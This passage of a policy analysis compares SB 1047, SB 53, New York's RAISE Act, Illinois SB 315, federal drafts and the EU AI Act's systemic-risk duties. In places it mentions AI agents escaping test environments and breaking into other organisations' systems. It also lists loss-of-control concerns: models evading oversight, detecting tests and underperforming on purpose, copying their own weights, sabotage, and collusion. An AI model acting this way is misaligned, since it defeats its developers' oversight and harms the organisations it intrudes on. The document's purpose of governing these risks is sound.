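Reasonable care is a test of the developer's conduct rather than of the model, so a careful developer can pass it while still unsure about its model. An unsure developer could not make a positive safety determination. The difference matters most for misalignment, because a developer can rarely rule out that a model will do something unintended. The final bill required developers to take precautions against such behaviour, but not to guarantee that it would never happen. In that respect it was closer to the traditional rule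 on dog bites than to California's stricter one. But developers of covered models could no longer avoid the duties by declaring their own models safe.

### Penalties, court orders and contracts

SB 1047's final text capped civil penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for any later one. That cost was based on average cloud prices at the time of training, even if the developer had paid less. For a $200 million training run, the caps would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a second. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, regardless of training cost.

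These penalties were available only if a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property, involved theft or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that never wrote a protocol would have owed no penalty until its failure led to harm or an imminent threat. However, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it) without showing harm. In the March version, a court could order the shutdown or deletion of a model, but only after harm or when there was an imminent threat.

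The Attorney General could also seek damages, which the percentage caps did not limit. These included punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. If a $200 million model had caused a loss of $500 million, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been $20 million, or 4 per cent of the loss, so damages were the main way to make the developer bear the cost. The penalties would have gone into a state enforcement fund. Victims could not sue under the bill, but they could still sue under other laws.

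A developer could not have used a contract to waive this liability or to shift it onto customers in exchange for access to its products. Any such term would have been void. A developer could not, for instance, have made a freight firm promise to pay whatever a court ordered after the developer released an unreasonably dangerous model. If affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, and this would have blocked recovery, a court would have had to hold them jointly liable.

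### New York's ban on deployment

New York's first RAISE bill also required a developer to have a written safety and security protocol and suitable safeguards before deploying a frontier model. It forbade deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but did not require a shutdown capability. It set fixed maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, so a developer with a $200 million model would have faced half the maximum penalty under SB 1047.

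Governor Hochul's chapter amendment removed the ban, along with the duty to have safeguards that prevented an unreasonable risk. It also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Even if a developer's own tests revealed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the New York law would no longer forbid it from releasing the model unless the release violated some other duty, such as the duty to follow its own published framework.

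Hochul had complained that the bill was not specific enough. The criticism was fair as to the ban, which did not define an unreasonable risk. But courts routinely apply equally open-ended standards to surgeons and lorry drivers, and the amendment did not replace the ban with a more precise one.

### The objections and what they deny

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that SB 1047 regulated AI technology rather than its "high-risk applications". If a law regulates applications, most of the duties fall on the hospital or bank that uses a model, so this objection denies part of the developer's responsibility. The objection makes sense for many everyday harms, since the danger of an invented number depends on whether it appears in a short story or a prescription. It is weaker when a model escapes from a test or abandons its assigned task, because there may be no high-risk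 application to regulate.

The coalition also argued that a developer could not foresee everything others might do with its model, and that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm". This objection denies the developer's responsibility more directly than any other, but it applies only when a user intended the harm. It doesn't cover an agent that robs a bank without being told to.

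For misuse, the argument has some technical support. The June version left developers responsible for models that other people had modified with less than a set amount of extra training, and the Assembly committee itself doubted that this was possible. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. OpenAI had reported that about 200,000 tokens of further training could begin to change a model's behaviour. That is roughly one part in 65 million, so someone with very little money might be able to undo a developer's safety work.

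Defenders of the bill replied that it required only reasonable care. According to the section-by-section summary, judges would often ask whether a criminal could have caused the same harm without the developer's model. If so, the harm would not count against the developer. A company did not have to predict each particular crime, but it had to test whether someone could modify the model dangerously, a kind of misuse that any developer can anticipate.

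Developers of open-weight models had a more practical complaint. They publish a model's numerical parameters so that anyone can download and change it, and they cannot switch off the copies, although early drafts seemed to require it. The June amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and the committee assured open-source programmers that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The ban on unreasonable risk still applied to the decision to publish, so some developers might have kept their models closed, which would have been a real loss to researchers. But this objection was about the rule's practical effects, and developers are still responsible for the decision to publish, which only they can make and nobody can reverse.

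Opponents also dismissed the risks as hypothetical, and the bill's supporters partly conceded this. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote that models of the size it covered did not yet publicly exist, and the Assembly committee considered it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. Both committees quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if legislators waited for concrete harm. The Senate committee added that leading developers had promised the White House similar safeguards in 2023, including outside testing before release. This objection concerns when the law should act, so someone who makes it can still hold a developer responsible once harm occurs. The objection has also weakened since 2024. No AI agent is known to have caused a critical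 harm, but agents have broken out of their limits and into other organisations' systems, which was mostly a prediction then.

Newsom's veto message drew on several of these arguments. He complained that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, and he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others on "specific, known risks" that he had signed the previous month. But he rejected the claim that California had no problem to solve, and he wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. He objected to the bill's method and evidence but did not dispute the developer's responsibility.

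The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That describes SB 53 better than SB 1047, under which a court could also have found the policy inadequate or the model too dangerous to release. Newsom was right that the bill was stringent. His point about basic functions is weaker, because a model that can help plan a cyberattack still has that ability when it is used for basic tasks such as summarising email.

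### Binding limits return in 2026

In June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic called for stronger limits than California had considered. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the US government the power to stop or discourage the release of models that carried a significant risk of catastrophe. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough".

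OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that under this plan an outside evaluator would examine models but could not stop a deployment. The two companies therefore agreed that outsiders should check a developer's work, but disagreed about who should decide whether to deploy a model after a bad evaluation.

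In July, members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

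Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was much weaker than its June proposal suggested. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would not have deferred to the department or to outside evaluators, and it would have had to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the language on state law.

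On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers including loss of control. The government could block releases, internal use or training that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. Other rules would limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors and how fast the whole industry advanced.

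SB 1047's auditors would have checked whether a company complied with the law, whereas the testers in Amodei's plan would examine the model itself. The final California bill let the developer decide first whether to release a model, subject to a court's later judgment, while Amodei's plan would have the government decide beforehand. The plan would also restrict training, as SB 1047's March version did, but the ban in the bill's final text did not cover training.

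In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". He thinks loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back. A developer who accepts that can hardly blame a misaligned model on bad luck. After an accident, though, a company might use government approval as a new excuse. American law is divided on whether such approval protects a company. The Supreme Court has barred many state-law claims over medical devices that passed the strictest federal review, but has allowed patients to sue over inadequate warnings on approved drugs.

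According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

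## The duty to publish a safety framework and follow it in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 largely lets a developer decide how careful it has to be, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court decide. The developer must publish a framework describing how it will deal with catastrophic risk, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. New York adopted the same arrangement in the amended RAISE Act, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2026.

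### What a developer has to write, publish and obey

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. These include how the company decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what it then does to reduce the risk, and how it reviews those measures before releasing the model. The framework must also cover outside assessment and the protection of unreleased models against theft. The item closest to misalignment is the risk that a model the company uses internally gets around the company's oversight.

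The statute requires a framework to cover these topics but lets the developer decide how to address each one. It does not set a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model. A framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, but the developer could choose to use them rarely.

Once a large developer has a safety framework, the law requires it to keep the promises it made there. If a developer promises that an outside laboratory will test every model that can carry out a cyberattack without human help, it breaks the law by releasing such a model without that test, even though no legislature required it.

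SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law accepts a system card, a technical document that AI companies commonly publish about a new model's abilities and risks, in place of a separate report.

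The report is due only when a company makes a model available to third parties. A model that only the company's own staff use can stay out of public view, even if it is the most capable one the company has. SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law. Because the clause covers "any" assessment, it does not itself oblige a developer to make one, and that obligation has to come from the company's own framework.

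SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers from misstating their compliance with their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so it should also cover interviews and social media posts. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. In the cyberattack example, a developer that skipped the test and then told a newspaper that the laboratory had approved the model would commit a further violation. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must say what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

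### The working group's "trust but verify"

In June 2025, the working group that Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047 published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The group's leaders, the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, described their principles as "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". In July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 into a disclosure law for the largest companies and credited that approach (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

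SB 53 relies far more on companies' own precautions than on verifying them. It requires no outside audit, and no state agency inspects models under it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General make further rules, but the final version only has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes this gap in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The paper expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, which may catch only fairly egregious cases. It also quotes the working group's own warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". The working group had cited tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding even though the evidence was available, and concluded that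 someone independent had to check the industry's claims. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

Without audits, employees are an important source of evidence, and SB 53 protects some of them. A developer may not silence or punish a covered employee who reports a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.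 Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way. An engineer from another department who happened to find a concealed test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

### What New York and Illinois changed

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compared the California and New York laws in February and found that both centre on "an identical set of transparency requirements". New York differs mainly in who supervises the companies. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years or when ownership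 changes. If the company is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. The office can charge $1,000 a day for a missing statement or uncorrected false information.

The New York office can issue regulations, including "additional reporting or publication requirements". If frameworks were vague, the office might require companies to publish more about their tests or explain how they chose their danger thresholds. That power concerns disclosure, so it would be a weak basis for telling a company how safe its model has to be. No California agency has this much authority over frameworks. The state's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of California's.

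Illinois's SB 315 also requires frameworks, transparency reports and ownership filings. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from shortly before the governor signed the bill, identifies a more important addition, a requirement that large developers undergo independent third-party audits. In the cyberattack example, an auditor could ask the outside laboratory for its results instead of taking the developer's word. But if the developer had never promised a test in its framework, an auditor who only compared the company's conduct with that framework would find nothing wrong.

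The table compares these laws with the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026.

| Text | Outside audit | Maximum civil penalty | Ownership filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | None | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act, amended (New York) | None | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Yes |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Compulsory for large developers | $3 million for later violations | Yes |
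| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Every six months, by a licensed organisation | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | No |

### How much a violation costs

A developer enters the upper tier of the state laws when its annual revenue passes $500 million. For a company just above that line, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and New York's $3 million for a repeat violation is 0.6 per cent. These caps do not rise as a company grows, so for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is only 0.005 per cent. If postponing a release by a month cost that developer even a thousandth of the month's revenue, it would lose more than California's maximum penalty.

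A developer's total penalty could exceed $1 million, because the cap applies to each violation and SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. A court might treat a company that ignored its framework for ninety days as having committed one violation or ninety. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the federal draft clearly limits a continuing violation to $1 million a day, while the state laws do not, so a state might seek several penalties for a single day. The Attorney General could also seek a separate penalty for each duty the developer breached. A developer that skipped a promised test, left the omission out of its transparency report and then lied about it might owe up to $3 million, though the court must set each penalty according to the severity of the violation.

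A public finding that a company broke its own safety promises might hurt the company more than the penalty, especially if its customers are banks or hospitals. This is a guess about how customers would react, and nothing in the statute guarantees it.

### Whether a company can rewrite its way out

The penalties matter only if a company has made a commitment it can break. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company can discard a commitment, even at the expense of public safety, "simply by publishing an updated policy". It adds that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from saying that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant.

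The text of the law largely supports the complaint about rewriting. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which nobody has to approve. The wording even seems to let a company change its framework before publishing the new version, so the public could spend up to 30 days reading promises that no longer hold.

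A developer cannot excuse an earlier violation by rewriting its framework. If it skipped a promised test on 1 March, deleting the promise on 10 March would not undo the violation. The ban on false statements also covers the developer's justification for the change, so it could not cite new safety research if its real reason was to release a model before a rival did. The change must also be public, so employees, journalists and legislators can ask why the company lowered its standards. Some companies will keep their standards to avoid that embarrassment, but this check works only if someone with influence is paying attention.

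The state may be able to penalise a developer that publishes an empty framework under SB 53, so the complaint about such frameworks is slightly overstated. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the state can penalise a developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". A page announcing that the company ignores such risks would contain no protocols, so the Attorney General could argue that it was not a framework. A document with a few vague procedures would be much harder to challenge, because the law sets no minimum quality for them.

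The design also gives developers a reason to promise less. If one developer promises outside testing and a rival does not, both can release equally dangerous models without it, and only the developer that made the promise breaks the law. Under SB 1047's standard of reasonable care, the rival would have been at least as liable. SB 53 therefore makes developers answerable for dishonesty and for failing to follow their own frameworks, but how much safety they owe the public depends mostly on what they chose to promise.

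### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over one of these promises became public within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026.

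OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to guard against behaviour such as acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. Altman had said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity, meaning OpenAI thought it capable of facilitating significant cyber harm. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these misalignment safeguards in place before releasing the model.

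OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in the company's tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to assess such autonomy and used tests of related abilities as proxies.

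The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that breaking SB 53 would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies, which may choose and change their own safety plans as long as they do not violate or lie about them.

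The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When it sued OpenAI in November, it described the case as being about cybersecurity incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the office accuses the company of misleading the public and of developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

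If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI's good faith would not be a complete defence, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers false statements but not the duty to follow the framework. An honest mistake could still reduce the penalty, since the amount depends on severity.

A court would have a harder decision if it found the wording truly ambiguous. In contract disputes, judges often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state. But judges are also reluctant to penalise conduct that a rule did not clearly forbid, because people need fair warning of what the law requires. That concern is weaker when the company wrote the rule.

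If OpenAI's explanation in its safety report changed what the framework meant, it was a material modification, and the company had to publish a modified framework with a justification. Otherwise, developers could avoid even SB 53's light requirements for changing an inconvenient promise by reinterpreting it in a system card.

OpenAI had promised to guard against deception and sabotage by its models, and this language of misalignment gave the Midas Project a standard to hold it to. But OpenAI's description of GPT-5.3-Codex also affected what the company was obliged to do. OpenAI judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy and concluded that it could release it without the extra safeguards.

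### The case for letting developers write the standard

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. They note that in the year after it passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without permission, so risks that had been hypothetical became documented. The American Enterprise Institute calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Brookings values the change from years of voluntary promises to commitments that the state can enforce. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also reports signs of a wider consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has turned against state regulation.

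The argument about speed is strong against detailed technical rules, since a law could easily prescribe a test that is obsolete a year later. It is weaker against SB 1047's standard of reasonable care, which changes as careful companies change their practice. A better argument for SB 53 is that violations are easier to prove. The state needs the company's promise and evidence of what the company did, whereas proving a lack of reasonable care would require experts to testify about what a careful company would have done, in an industry with few companies and little settled practice. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that written promises are less clear than they look, but a court could still resolve that dispute mostly by reading OpenAI's documents.

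Singer, Ziosi and colleagues do not present SB 53 as sufficient. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They also think California still has to decide how detailed a framework should be. No state agency can impose an answer under SB 53, so a binding one would have to come from the legislature or from a court ruling on an inadequate framework. Some of the report's contributors have a stake in the approach. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 working group, now works at Anthropic, and another contributor, Michael Chen, has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Part of the evaluation therefore comes from someone who helped design the policy, though this does not make the contributors' arguments wrong.

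California has also begun work on verification. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two further laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state gives credentials to independent auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors, starting in 2029. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether to go further. The options included compulsory verification, auditors stationed inside companies and kill switches. Two months later, the state released "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards would limit developers' freedom to choose their own level of safety. They may take a while if they require a new statute,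 since most California bills take effect only in the January after they pass.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

Under the US doctrine of preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how the Trump administration then tried other ways to limit these laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the US attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July,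 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC says the commission has none either. Butler is right about the executive order, because it only directs federal officials, who would still have to persuade a court that a state statute conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. But a lawsuit may have an effect before any ruling. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before a court had decided either case, the state replaced it with a law based on notices. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

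Congress could displace the state laws much more securely. The Great American AI Act would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. In return, the draft would put much of those laws' content into federal law and add audits every six months. Under OpenAI's plan from the same month, Congress would write the three state laws into federal law and then override the states. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this "reverse federalism".

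A single set of national rules would be simpler for developers but would make weaknesses in the framework duty harder to fix. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that California can update its law in any year, while changing a federal statute can take several years even when most people agree on the change. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency set minimum standards and revise them.

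The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the executive branch's efforts. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. Existing duties might survive because the bill says "new", though a court could read the word differently. The bill would still allow general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for minors.

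None of these federal efforts had become law by the end of November 2026, and Democrats take over the House in January. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive only if it protected people more than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is more protective. That could be hard to decide, because a state law can be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. SB 53, for example, requires an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, which the draft Great American AI Act does not, but it doesn't require audits, as the draft does.

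## The European duty to assess and reduce systemic risk

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to reduce that risk, whether or not it has promised to. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these developers through its AI Office and can decide that a developer has not done enough.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the digital omnibus, which mostly changed other parts of it. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) explains that the omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content about people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The omnibus did not change the rules on which models pose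 a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, from a consolidated text of July 2026 that marks every change the omnibus made, has no marked changes.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

A model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also add a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, an advisory group of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, including the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. The Commission could therefore add a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations if it proved unusually capable. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 would miss dangerous models below its threshold, whereas the European law lets regulators include them.

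The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the relevant part of the preamble, explains that training a large model takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing power in advance. If a company commits in January to a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations, its two weeks probably start then, even if the run lasts until summer.

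Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but it has to show that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics. For instance, it might argue that an inefficient training run used a great deal of computation but produced a mediocre model. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification. If the Commission classified the model by its own decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. If that request fails, it has to wait another six months before asking again.

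### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The Act calls the responsible company the "provider", meaning the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Businesses that adapt existing models become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a business usually becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one-third of the computation that went into the original model. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to take more than 2 × 10^25. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses one-third of the 10^25 threshold instead.

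In practice the original developer nearly always keeps the duties, and it cannot pass them to a customer just because the customer has fine-tuned the model. But computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. The California Assembly committee that examined SB 1047 noted that it might take little extra training to undo a developer's safety work. A company that did this to a European model would fall far below the one-third threshold and would not have to assess the risk it had created. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by committing developers who sign it to safeguards that can withstand such fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model.

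### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets out the additional duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents. Above all, they must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", including risks that arise during development.

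The words "at Union level" limit the duty to dangers on a European scale. A developer would not breach it merely because its model gave one hospital in Lyon bad advice. But the article does not specify how far a developer must reduce a risk. If new safeguards halve the chance that an agent will break into other companies' systems, the developer has mitigated the risk, but the Commission could still consider the remaining risk too high. SB 1047 would have settled such a question by whether the developer took reasonable care. The EU left the details to codes of practice and technical standards.

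### How the Code turns the duties into steps

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code gives developers a way to comply with Article 55. Like SB 53, it starts with a framework in which the company explains how it manages risk. However, the framework must be "state-of-the-art", and the company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any it has now.

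Before releasing a model, the developer carries out a full assessment, which starts with identifying the risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that every developer must consider four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer then looks for other risks and writes scenarios of how each one could lead to harm.

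Next, the developer analyses each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Some of the testing has to be open-ended so that the developer can find behaviour it did not expect. This makes it harder to argue after an accident that nobody knew what to test for. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods.

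The developer compares the results with acceptance criteria it set in advance. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must be measurable tiers based on what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a developer might define the first tier as finding known flaws in software, the second as breaking into a poorly defended network and the third as breaking into a bank. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. The developer must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin, because a test may underestimate a model and a safeguard may fail.

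The developer may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it, so a signatory that discovers an unacceptable risk during training must address it before continuing.

By the time of release, the developer sends the AI Office a safety and security model report. In it, the developer explains why the remaining risks are acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, and how it decided to proceed. For each relevant test, the developer includes at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model received and produced, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. The developer must update the report if a serious incident or a near miss undermines its reasoning. It generally updates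 the reports on its most capable models every six months even without such an event.

The report must also describe how the developer intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow and the requests it should refuse. If the model turns out to be misaligned, regulators can compare its behaviour with this description, and the developer would find it difficult to claim that it had never meant to rule that behaviour out.

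The Code recommends that companies make the executives who run research or products responsible for the risks of that work, and that another executive with no stake in those activities monitor how they manage those risks.

### What developers must examine for loss of control

For loss of control, a signatory must consider what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. The relevant abilities include working autonomously, planning far ahead, evading human oversight, recognising when it is being tested, copying or improving itself, and automating AI research. The relevant inclinations include misalignment, lawlessness, resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. The signatory must also consider the model's circumstances, such as which tools it can use and how closely people supervise it.

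A model can have an ability without being inclined to use it. One that could easily break out of a test environment might never try, so its developer might want to treat it as safe. Under the Code, a company must include abilities when it defines its risk tiers, and may also consider inclinations. This is sensible because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, and evaluators must use methods that reduce this danger.

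The security rules go further in treating the model as a possible culprit, listing AI models as "insider threats" alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. A developer must guard against a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage or sabotaging the company's work. One way to do this is to run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to other systems. The comparison with a treacherous employee, which critics such as Higgins would presumably dislike, gives the company a duty to contain the model. If a developer has promised to examine its model for misalignment and later announces that the model was misaligned, that raises the question of how thorough the examination was.

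### A regulator's judgment and a developer's promise

In the earlier example of a model that can carry out cyberattacks, California could penalise the developer for skipping an outside test only if the developer's framework had promised one. In Europe, the AI Office can ask how the developer assessed the risk and decide that the assessment was inadequate. The developer cannot reduce its duty under Article 55 by rewriting its framework or by promising little in it.

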